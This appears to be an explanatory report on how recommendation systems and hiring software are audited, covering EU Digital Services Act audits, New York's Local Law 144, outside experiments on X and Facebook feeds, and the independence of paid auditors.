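EY audited both Facebook and YouTube, but tested the same duty differently on each. A positive conclusion for Facebook means EY was satisfied that a control existed and that users could find it. For YouTube, it also means EY saw the recommendations change, but it doesn't show by how much. A setting that replaced five videos in a hundred would be of little use to somebody trying to escape dieting videos.

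EY's audit of Facebook and FTI's audit of X both covered Article 27's duty to explain the main parameters of recommendation systems. EY followed ten steps, which included questioning managers, reading Facebook's terms and its "system cards" (public descriptions of how its algorithms work), and examining one sample change to a recommendation system. FTI relied on X's public information and internal documents. It had planned more testing but cut it back because it lacked the experts to guide the work. EY checked more than FTI did, but it mostly checked whether Facebook's documents were in order.

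TikTok's auditor found that the company had not fully complied with the same duty. The auditor did extra work, which included asking TikTok to evaluate its own settings against its own benchmarks.

According to the institute's summaries, none of the six audits used simulated users, which are accounts registered as particular kinds of people to record what the feed shows them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding them to DSA checks to make the checks deeper and more independent. The regulation already allows this. Simulated users would be most useful for checking the risk duties, where it matters what people see.

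### The duty to assess and reduce risks

Articles 34 and 35 come closest to addressing whether a feed does harm. A platform must assess "systemic risks" (such as damage to elections, public health or children's well-being), including any from its algorithms, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The 2024 regulation requires auditors to examine whether the company missed a risk, whether it checked its assumptions with the people most affected, and how the risk changed after each measure.

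Auditors in the first round mostly checked procedures. Albert read all 19 reports and found that auditors had asked whether platforms had documented a process and matched each risk to a measure. Three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say that any particular feature should have had one. Their caution was partly justified, because nobody had settled how much risk is too much.

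The second round had similar results. Auditors' conclusions on whether platforms had properly identified and assessed their risks were 32% positive, 45% positive with comments and 5% negative. Their conclusions on whether platforms had reduced the risks were 9% negative. Auditors reached no conclusion in about 18% of cases on each question.

KPMG describes the risk assessments as more mature in 2025. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the campaign groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change between the first and second sets in their coverage of elections and public debate. Both could be right, since a company can improve its paperwork without learning much more about how its feed affects an election.

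Many of the conclusions are missing because the European Contact Group, an audit industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors that in many cases they should give no conclusion on a duty the Commission was already investigating. The Commission may have evidence that the auditor has not seen, and an auditor whose conclusion proved wrong might face legal trouble. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok therefore gave no opinion on the main risk duties.

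Auditors can still give a useful opinion on duties the Commission is investigating if they state their evidence and claim no more confidence than they have. They routinely give opinions without seeing everything a regulator holds. An investigation may last years, and if auditors always stay silent about the duties involved, the public gets the least information about the platforms that worry the regulator most.

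FTI did not follow the industry's advice when it audited X. It concluded that X had broken its risk duties, even though the Commission had been investigating the company since December 2023. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation and advertising affected the risks. X told FTI that it had assessed the risks from its use of data but did not produce the assessment.

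FTI also criticised how X had handled its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X treated the policy only as a way to reduce harm, and FTI wanted it to also consider whether leaving the posts up created a risk. Auditors who checked only the paperwork could easily have missed this substantive point, and FTI raised it without extensive tests of the feed.

### Whether the findings changed anything

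X rejected FTI's recommendations on the risk duties, saying that the Commission was investigating those duties and might disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so the second report could not show whether X had fixed the problems found in the first. X broke no rule by changing auditors. The case shows that a company can publish a negative finding and carry on as before, as Pornhub also did.

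Other companies seem to have responded. Negative conclusions on recommendation algorithms fell from as many as a quarter to none, which suggests that platforms rewrote their explanations and added the missing controls. Negative conclusions on manipulative design fell from about 26% to 5%. The one service that failed in 2025 did so because of endless scrolling and time-limited offers, which users notice.

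The audits probably contributed to this, because a company that has to publish a list of its failures has a good reason to shorten it. But the Commission was also asking companies about the same duties, and some platforms may have persuaded auditors to accept easier benchmarks. Failures to tell people what happened to their reports tripled, so publication does not guarantee improvement. Auditors may also have looked harder in the second year.

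The clearest changes came from the Commission's own investigations and requests for information. TikTok withdrew a programme that paid users in the EU to watch videos after the Commission opened an investigation, and made the withdrawal binding in August 2024, about three months before the first audits appeared. LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers use sensitive data to target people after the Commission asked it about the practice. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information, 15 of which had led to investigations.

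The AliExpress case allows a direct comparison between a paid audit and a Commission investigation. The company's first auditor gave no opinion on its risk duties because the Commission was investigating. In 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million. According to extracts in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, the Commission found that the company had failed to properly assess how its recommendation and advertising systems helped spread illegal products, a question the auditor had left open.

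The €120 million fine on X also came from an investigation that began before the first audit, and the fine did not concern the risk duties that X had failed in FTI's audit. Nobody has shown that an audit finding started any of the cases that ended in a fine.

The reports may still help regulators in less visible ways. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators spent much of 2025 reading them to identify risks that recur across platforms. An auditor's negative conclusion could also strengthen a later case against the company, which would find it hard to claim it did not know about the problem.

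### New York's hiring audits

New York City requires a much narrower kind of audit. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

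The main number the law requires is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the software selects divided by the same share for the most selected group. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. For software that gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them, such as Hispanic women.

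American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a hiring practice deserves a closer look if its ratio is below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

The ratio is less reliable when the software has assessed few people. If it had assessed only 100 women and 100 men, a gap as large as 30% against 40% would arise by chance about 14% of the time even if the software treated them alike. With 1,000 of each, chance would almost never produce such a gap. The ratio also doesn't measure how the software treats people by age or disability, or whether it picks good workers.

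Even so, the measure is much clearer than anything in the DSA's risk duties. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, and a job applicant can understand it.

Few employers have published an audit. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

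The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such software, and others could decide that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice can argue that the software only helps them. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

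Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The audited software may have been fair, but employers with worse results had good reason to stop using their software or to decide that the law did not apply to them. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

The city did little to find out more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It found one breach when it checked 32 companies itself, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. About three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

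Complaints were always likely to be rare, because rejected applicants usually learn from the employer's notice that software was involved. Without a notice, they are unlikely to know they have a reason to complain. The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

The EU avoided much of this problem by publishing a list of the services that must undergo audits. Anyone can see when a report is missing, and a company that disputes its place on the list has to do so openly, as Amazon and Zalando have done in court. New York would find it harder to list every employer that uses hiring software, but it could require the far smaller number of vendors to register their products and tell the city who their customers are.

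## How outsiders measure a recommendation algorithm and what they have learned

Researchers outside the platforms have gone further than most of the EU's paid auditors in measuring what feeds show people. The best outside studies are now randomised experiments on thousands of real users. They show fairly clearly that the ranking on X, formerly Twitter, changes what people see, and less clearly that it changes what they think. The best evidence on Facebook comes from studies that Meta agreed to, and they found hardly any effect on political attitudes.

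### Five ways to examine a feed

Automated test accounts, which researchers often call sock puppets, are most useful in pairs. The auditor can give two accounts the same age and location, make only one linger on sad videos, and compare what each receives. One of the *Wall Street Journal*'s TikTok accounts, programmed to dwell on sadness, got "a deluge of depressing content" in under 30 minutes, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022). Finnish researchers repeated the experiment five months after the newspaper published it and did not see the same effect. TikTok may have changed its feed in the meantime, or the two teams may have programmed their accounts differently. Auditors can't repeat a test exactly, because recommendations also depend on what other users have been doing.

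When researchers program these accounts, they are also guessing how people behave. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes a study in which 100,000 automated YouTube accounts each watched 100 videos of a particular political leaning. The study concluded that YouTube steered users, especially right-leaning ones, towards increasingly radical videos. But other researchers found that real people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Both findings could be right, since the automated accounts show what YouTube recommends to somebody who watches 100 such videos, but not how many people do so.

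Data donation avoids the guesswork by using records from real users, who download their own data and hand it over or install a browser plug-in that records their feed. Its weakness is that volunteers are not typical users. Suppose keen followers of politics make up 10% of a platform's users but 60% of the donors, and that 40% of the posts they see are political, against 5% for everyone else. The donated feeds will be 26% political on average, while the true average for all users is 8.5%. Recruiting more donors in the same way would not correct the error.

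Some browser extensions go further and change the feed. They reorder the posts a platform sends before the user sees them, so outsiders can run experiments on real users without the platform's help. The technique is common enough to have a practical guide, *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024). But it generally works only on computers, while most people use these services on phones, and it tests the researchers' ranking rather than the platform's.

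Researchers can also read a platform's code, if the company publishes it, with the same limits as any white-box look at a feed.

The most powerful experiments are A/B tests, which need the company's help but also work on phones. Twitter had kept a control group out of its ranked timeline since 2016, and in 2021 it published a comparison covering several million users. The ranking favoured right-wing parties' content in six of the seven countries studied, all but Germany, and Twitter could not explain why. Companies decide which of these experiments to make public, and AlgorithmWatch doubts that many companies are credible enough to be believed when they publish.

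### From a vague risk to a measurement

Nobody can measure the DSA's "systemic risks", such as harm to users' mental health, as they stand. Meßmer and Degeling, who worked at a Berlin think tank, feared that this vagueness would lead to "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. They proposed a procedure with four steps and applied it to TikTok:

1. Study the platform and assemble a team. TikTok has a young audience and uses separate algorithms for its main "For You" feed, its page of followed accounts and its search suggestions, so the auditors have to choose one. The team should include people whom the harm affects, experts on that harm and experts on testing.
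2. Write a scenario that names the person affected, their circumstances, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect. In the example, the "For You" feed shows far too many videos of self-harm to somebody in their early twenties who is going through a personal crisis, which might worsen the mental health crisis among young adults. There will be more scenarios than money, so the team gives each a high or normal priority, based on how many people it affects, whether the harm is reversible and what the platform already does about it.
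3. List possible measurements, and rank them by how much of the scenario each could detect and how difficult it would be.
4. Compare the results with the scenario, recommend remedies and publish enough detail for others to repeat the work.

For the third step, Meßmer and Degeling consider three measurements. Auditors could collect the search results for self-harm terms over 30 days. They could run test accounts that pose as users aged 18 to 25, scroll for an hour a day and pause on videos about depression. Or they could survey 1,000 regular users about their experiences.

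Meßmer and Degeling suggest that collecting videos and surveying users might be enough. This seems optimistic, because a count of self-harm videos doesn't show whether the feed promotes them, and most users can only guess why they saw something. The test accounts are harder to run, but they are the only one of the three methods that directly tests whether the feed shows more self-harm videos in response to signs of distress. The auditors would have to decide beforehand how many such videos an hour is excessive, so that they couldn't choose a threshold afterwards to get the answer they wanted.

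An auditor who repeats a test after a platform has applied a remedy may wrongly conclude that the remedy worked. For example, if the first audit counted videos by hashtag and the platform then banned those hashtags, the count would fall even if users had switched to new ones.

### Working out amplification

Auditors usually describe what a ranking algorithm promotes by comparing its feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. If angry political posts fill 18% of the ranked feed and 12% of the chronological one, their amplification is 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5.

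The auditors then need to know whether chance could explain the gap. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from looking at a sample instead of every post. For the difference between two shares, with *n* posts in each sample, it is:

√(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ *n* + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ *n*)

With 200 posts in each sample, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, so the six-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. With 2,000 posts in each sample, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and the gap is about 5.3 standard errors, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

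But the formula treats every post as independent evidence, and posts from the same user's feed are not independent. Someone who follows 50 politicians will see a lot of politics, so the hundredth post in their feed adds little information to the first 20. If each user contributes *m* posts, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where ρ measures how alike the posts within one feed are, from 0 (no more alike than posts from different feeds) to 1 (identical).

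If ρ is 0.1 and the auditors take each sample of 2,000 posts from a different group of 20 users, with 100 posts from each user, the factor is 10.9. The standard error grows by the square root of that, about 3.3, and the gap shrinks from 5.3 standard errors to 1.6. The auditors have labelled ten times as many posts but can detect the gap no more reliably than before. If they instead take ten posts each from 200 users, the gap is still about 3.9 standard errors. They can also improve the comparison by taking both feeds from the same people, because a user's taste for politics then raises both shares.

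A precise ratio can still be hard to interpret. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic displacement of social trust*, the term "algorithmic amplification" emerged from public debate without a formal definition, and many people who use it agree that it is imprecise. Using a chronological feed as the baseline can also miss part of the algorithm's influence, because the feed includes accounts that the user followed after the algorithm suggested them. An amplification ratio of 1.5 also does not show whether users wanted the extra posts.

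### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Milli and colleagues asked users that question directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension recorded the first ten posts the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then read the posts in shuffled order, rated each one's emotions and politics, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

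Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. Posts in the ranked timeline expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological timeline, and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked post would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political posts, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers also felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked posts.

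People liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked timeline kept people on the site for longer. For politics, the ranking seems to have shown people posts they react to rather than posts they want, which weakens a platform's otherwise reasonable argument that ranking gives people what they want.

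The researchers also reordered the posts in each person's timeline by what that person said they wanted. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer posts by political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents hardly fell. Ranking posts this way might therefore make a feed calmer but also more one-sided, though the researchers had only about 20 posts per person to rearrange.

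The study's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study recorded each feed at a single moment, so it could not show whether the extra anger had any lasting effect.

### Reordering the feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that *Science* published in 2025. During the American election campaign of summer 2024, 1,256 X users installed an extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers classed about one post in ten as divisive, meaning that it expressed at least four of these attitudes.

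After three days of normal feeds, the extension changed what participants saw for a week. It pushed divisive posts far down for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while two control groups kept their normal feeds. Exposure to divisive posts fell by 91% in the first experiment but rose by only 23% in the second. The rise was smaller because the researchers could not search all of X's posts and had to take divisive ones from other participants' feeds.

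Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer divisive posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points cooler. The researchers say each change equals roughly three years of the long-term shift in American attitudes.

The 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.15 to 4.06 points of warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 points of cooling, so either effect could be close to zero. The result is more convincing because the two experiments moved people in opposite directions and short surveys inside the feed gave similar figures. Most participants did not notice that the extension had affected their feed, which makes it less likely that they were trying to please the researchers. But the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The extra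 posts made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but this had faded by the final survey.

The changes did not significantly affect how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. This suggests a platform could demote such posts without losing much engagement, although a loss too small for this experiment to detect could still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

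The experiment doesn't show whether X's own ranking promotes divisive posts, because nobody in it used X without an algorithm. The control groups saw X's ranking and the others saw an altered version of it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people finished.

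Some participants also recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The last column here applies the ratio explained above to the recorded shares:

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
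| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |

These shares come from more than 250,000 posts but fewer than 1,400 recordings, so the researchers calculated their standard errors by participant rather than by post. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, although the ranking boosted conservative posts more. The largest change was to news organisations, which lost more than half their share.

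The effect on opinions depended on which feed people had been using. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. It also moved them 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The ranking did not detectably change which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

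Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. About three times as many participants had started on the ranked feed, so the study would probably have detected a reversal of the same size. The researchers think the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the ranking was switched off. If they are right, offering users a chronological feed, as platforms often do, may not undo the ranked feed's earlier effects.

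The explanation is plausible but not certain. Only 24% of participants had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not do so for traits they had not measured, such as a dislike of being steered. The main findings are based on about 1,200 people, and the shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents.

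Working independently of X also limited the study. For most participants, the researchers had to rely on self-reports that they had stayed on the assigned setting (85% said they mostly or always had), and the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably. X could have checked everyone's settings and enrolled far more people.

Gauthier and colleagues found no change in feelings towards the other party, but Piccardi and colleagues did. The two results are compatible because Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of the most hostile posts, a much sharper change than switching between X's two settings.

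### What X's published code revealed

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes the ranking as "publicly auditable" from then on, but the public could audit only the published code, not the feeds users saw.

Outsiders could check which reactions Twitter's ranking was designed to reward. In April 2023 it combined predictions of ten reactions, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. According to the accompanying notes, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Readers of the code also quickly found labels that recorded whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and removed them.

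Twitter did not publish the trained models that made the predictions or the data it had trained them on, and it withheld code for advertising and safety. Outsiders therefore could not reproduce a real user's feed from a set of posts. They also could not confirm that Twitter's servers were running the published version, or tell when the company changed a weight.

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment a few months after the release and still had to record people's feeds to learn which posts the ranking promoted. A reader could not have worked out the decline in news from the weights alone, because the decline depends on how millions of users react to news.

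In January 2026 X published code for a replacement recommendation algorithm that relies on a model based on Grok, the AI developed by Musk's company xAI. The new system learns most of its behaviour from users' past activity and has few hand-written rules, so there is less in the code to inspect. The release gave the general formula for combining the predictions but not the weight given to each, so outsiders could no longer compare the value of a reply with that of a like, as they could in 2023.

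### What Meta's cooperation made possible

The largest collaboration between a platform and outside academics took place around the 2020 American election. Facebook (2020) announced that the researchers would register their plans in advance and publish their findings free of charge. It also said that it would release de-identified data and that an independent observer would comment on the process. The company, now called Meta, paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it and had the final say over the analysis. Meta could not block any results.

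Inside access let researchers study far more people. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analysed what Facebook's American adult users saw, at a time when 231 million people in the country used it each month. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. No donation project could have produced these figures, because they describe nearly all users and donation projects cover only volunteers.

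Nyhan and colleagues then ran an experiment on 23,377 consenting users. For three months, Facebook showed the treated group fewer posts from like-minded sources, reducing their share of the posts users saw from about 54% to 36%. The researchers detected no change in any of the eight political attitudes they had planned to measure. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is about the size of the shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

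In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave other users a chronological feed for the same three months. These users used Facebook and Instagram less and saw different political content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

The results are good evidence that these changes had little effect on most people's attitudes within three months, but much weaker evidence that Facebook's algorithm has no political influence. Guess and colleagues only tested switching the algorithm off. On X, switching it off had no detectable effect either, but switching it on did.

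The experiments also left almost everyone else's feed unchanged. Participants in the like-minded experiment made up about 0.01% of Facebook's American users, so politicians and publishers had no reason to change what they wrote. If the ranking influences politics by rewarding angry campaigning, it would affect the treated and control groups alike, and the experiment would not detect it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials are better suited to measuring effects on individuals than effects on a whole society, such as polarisation.

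Facebook's internal data did not settle every argument about the platform. Another paper from the project concluded that the ranking increased the separation between liberal and conservative news audiences. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, disputed this, saying the evidence pointed to no overall increase.

### "Independence by permission"

The observer was Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who spent more than 500 hours watching the researchers' meetings. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he said the work was rigorous and trustworthy. But he did not think the project should be a model for others, because it had "independence by permission from Meta".

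The academics could interpret the results as they liked, but Meta had more influence over what they studied. It could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Meta let them switch off a feature or remove the ranking, but turned down proposals to test whether new kinds of feed would reduce polarisation. The academics also never had the raw data on their own computers. Meta's researchers ran the analyses while the academics watched on a shared screen.

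This made it hard for the academics to know what they were missing. One team wanted data on who was connected to whom, and Meta did not provide it. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that it would have been possible to provide this data and that another team on the project was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

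Meta also recommended finishing the papers on the experiments first. Its researchers had expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and the early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. The order had an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse, and the academics agreed to it. The project planned 17 papers and was still producing them in May 2025, when Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) released one, nearly two years after the early results began shaping the debate.

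Nick Clegg of Meta used the first four papers to argue that there was little evidence that Meta's platforms alone caused harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond what the papers showed, and *Science* objected too. The academics did persuade Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

The arrangement protected the results from company interference much better than it protected the choice of questions. Even if a company cannot suppress a finding, it can decline the experiment that might produce it, and readers of the published papers would have no way of knowing.

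### The emergency changes

The most serious dispute concerns Facebook's behaviour during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the November 2020 election. These "break-glass" measures, as the company called them, were meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so for roughly half of it the control group's feeds were ranked by an algorithm with these emergency changes.

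Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% while the emergency measures could have been in force. They argued that readers of the earlier study might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm was good at limiting misinformation.

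The random assignment was still sound, so Guess and colleagues correctly measured the difference between a chronological feed and the ranking Facebook was using at the time. The dispute is over whether that ranking was typical.

A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency changes affected the result. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, its share in the ranked feed was 59.1, a cut of 41%. If the emergency changes reduced that figure by 24% throughout the study, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1 ÷ 0.76), and the normal ranking would have cut untrustworthy content by 22%. The true correction could be smaller, because the changes covered only part of the period, or larger, because a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden some of their effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. The normal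 ranking probably still reduced untrustworthy content, but by less than the study found.

The original authors replied that their results applied to the algorithm in use during the study, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They agreed that readers should not extend the results to other periods, noted that they had warned in the paper that a different ranking might give different results, and stood by their overall conclusions. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but readers could not have learned from the warning that Facebook had changed its ranking halfway through the study.

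It is less clear what the academics knew. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and a disputed election was reason enough to make them. But Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows when researchers are studying its algorithm could improve it for that period. Platforms do not register their changes in advance, as academics do with experiments, and the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes were made or what effect they had. A dated log of major ranking changes would let researchers check which version of the algorithm their control group had used. It would also help independent researchers. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed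 its algorithm during their seven-week study without their knowing.

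## Can an auditor be independent of the firm it examines?

The academics who studied Facebook in 2020 took no money from Meta, but Meta still decided which experiments they could run. Paid auditors usually have more ties to the company they examine, which may choose them, pay them, decide what they see, edit what they publish and decide whether to rehire them. Removing one of these ties does not remove the others. AISI, for example, does not depend on developers for money but still needs their consent to test their models before release.

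The DSA restricts an auditor's other business with a platform, but the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, which allowed X to replace FTI after a critical report.

### Audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes "audit-washing" as the use of a weak audit to gain undeserved trust. It compares this to greenwashing, in which a company claims credit for environmental work it has not done. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several Google services during the same period. Assessments of this kind measure a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard.

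The think tank's main example is less convincing. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, in July 2020, called some of Facebook's decisions to leave up posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook chose its auditor and still got an independent report, and publishing 89 pages of severe criticism can hardly have earned it undeserved trust. The weakness was that nobody could compel Facebook to make the changes the auditors wanted, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said it would not make all of them.

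Auditors can also argue that they have a commercial reason to be honest. An auditor's approval is worth buying only if people believe it, so an auditor that hides a fault risks its business with every client.

Whether this is enough depends largely on how likely exposure is and how many clients the auditor could lose. Suppose an auditor has 20 clients, each paying £1 million a year, and finds a serious fault at one of them. If reporting the fault brings a 50% chance of losing that client, reporting costs £500,000 a year on average. If hiding it brings a 2% chance of exposure, and exposure would drive away all 20 clients, hiding it costs £400,000 on average, so the auditor is slightly better off keeping quiet. Reporting becomes the better choice once the chance of exposure passes 2.5%. An auditor with only two clients has less to lose from exposure, so the chance would have to pass 25%. There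 are few frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them is closer to the second case.

Concern for reputation can also fail to keep a large firm's auditors independent. Enron paid the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen could easily have afforded to lose the client, but the partners who handled the account had far more at stake in keeping it than the firm did. Andersen collapsed after Enron's fraud came out.

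A reputation for rigour attracts business only if the audited companies' investors, insurers or customers care who did the audit. Otherwise, companies may prefer an auditor known for leniency.

### The trial in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on this comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, and randomly moved about half of them to a new system:

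1. The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was well above what plants usually paid.
3. Other technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and took the same readings again.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks earned more.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors repeatedly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% did.

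Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Many auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully only at plants under the new one. That suggests the false reports came from the way plants hired auditors rather than from a few dishonest audit firms. Gujarat adopted random assignment more widely in 2015.

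The trial changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Without rechecks, a randomly assigned auditor might have invented readings to save money.

The conflict of interest in Gujarat closely resembles the DSA's, and the remedy would transfer best to duties an auditor can check by counting. A second team could draw a fresh sample of 200 reports of illegal content and check whether the platform replied to as many as the first auditor found. It could also recalculate the impact ratios in New York's hiring audits. If the figures differed by more than chance would explain, the regulator could stop assigning work to the first auditor.

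An algorithm audit is harder to recheck than a chimney inspection, where the law sets a limit and two people can measure the same smoke. Nobody has set a limit for a feed's effect on public debate, so a second auditor who disagreed with the first might just be making a different judgement. Feeds and models also change every few weeks, so the company would have to preserve the version the first auditor saw for a recheck to mean anything.

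Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, which gave owners a reason to clean up once auditors started reporting honestly. Honest audits would probably change less where a bad result has no consequences. Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors, which frontier AI lacks. The harder questions for frontier AI are about what developers let evaluators see and publish, since nobody is accusing the evaluators of inventing results.

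### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In its first review, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to the public version were justified on balance. METR (2026) was much more critical, concluding in May 2026 that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey whose small sample and coarse questions made it poor evidence of the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR more access after that, which is modest evidence that a critical auditor can keep its client.

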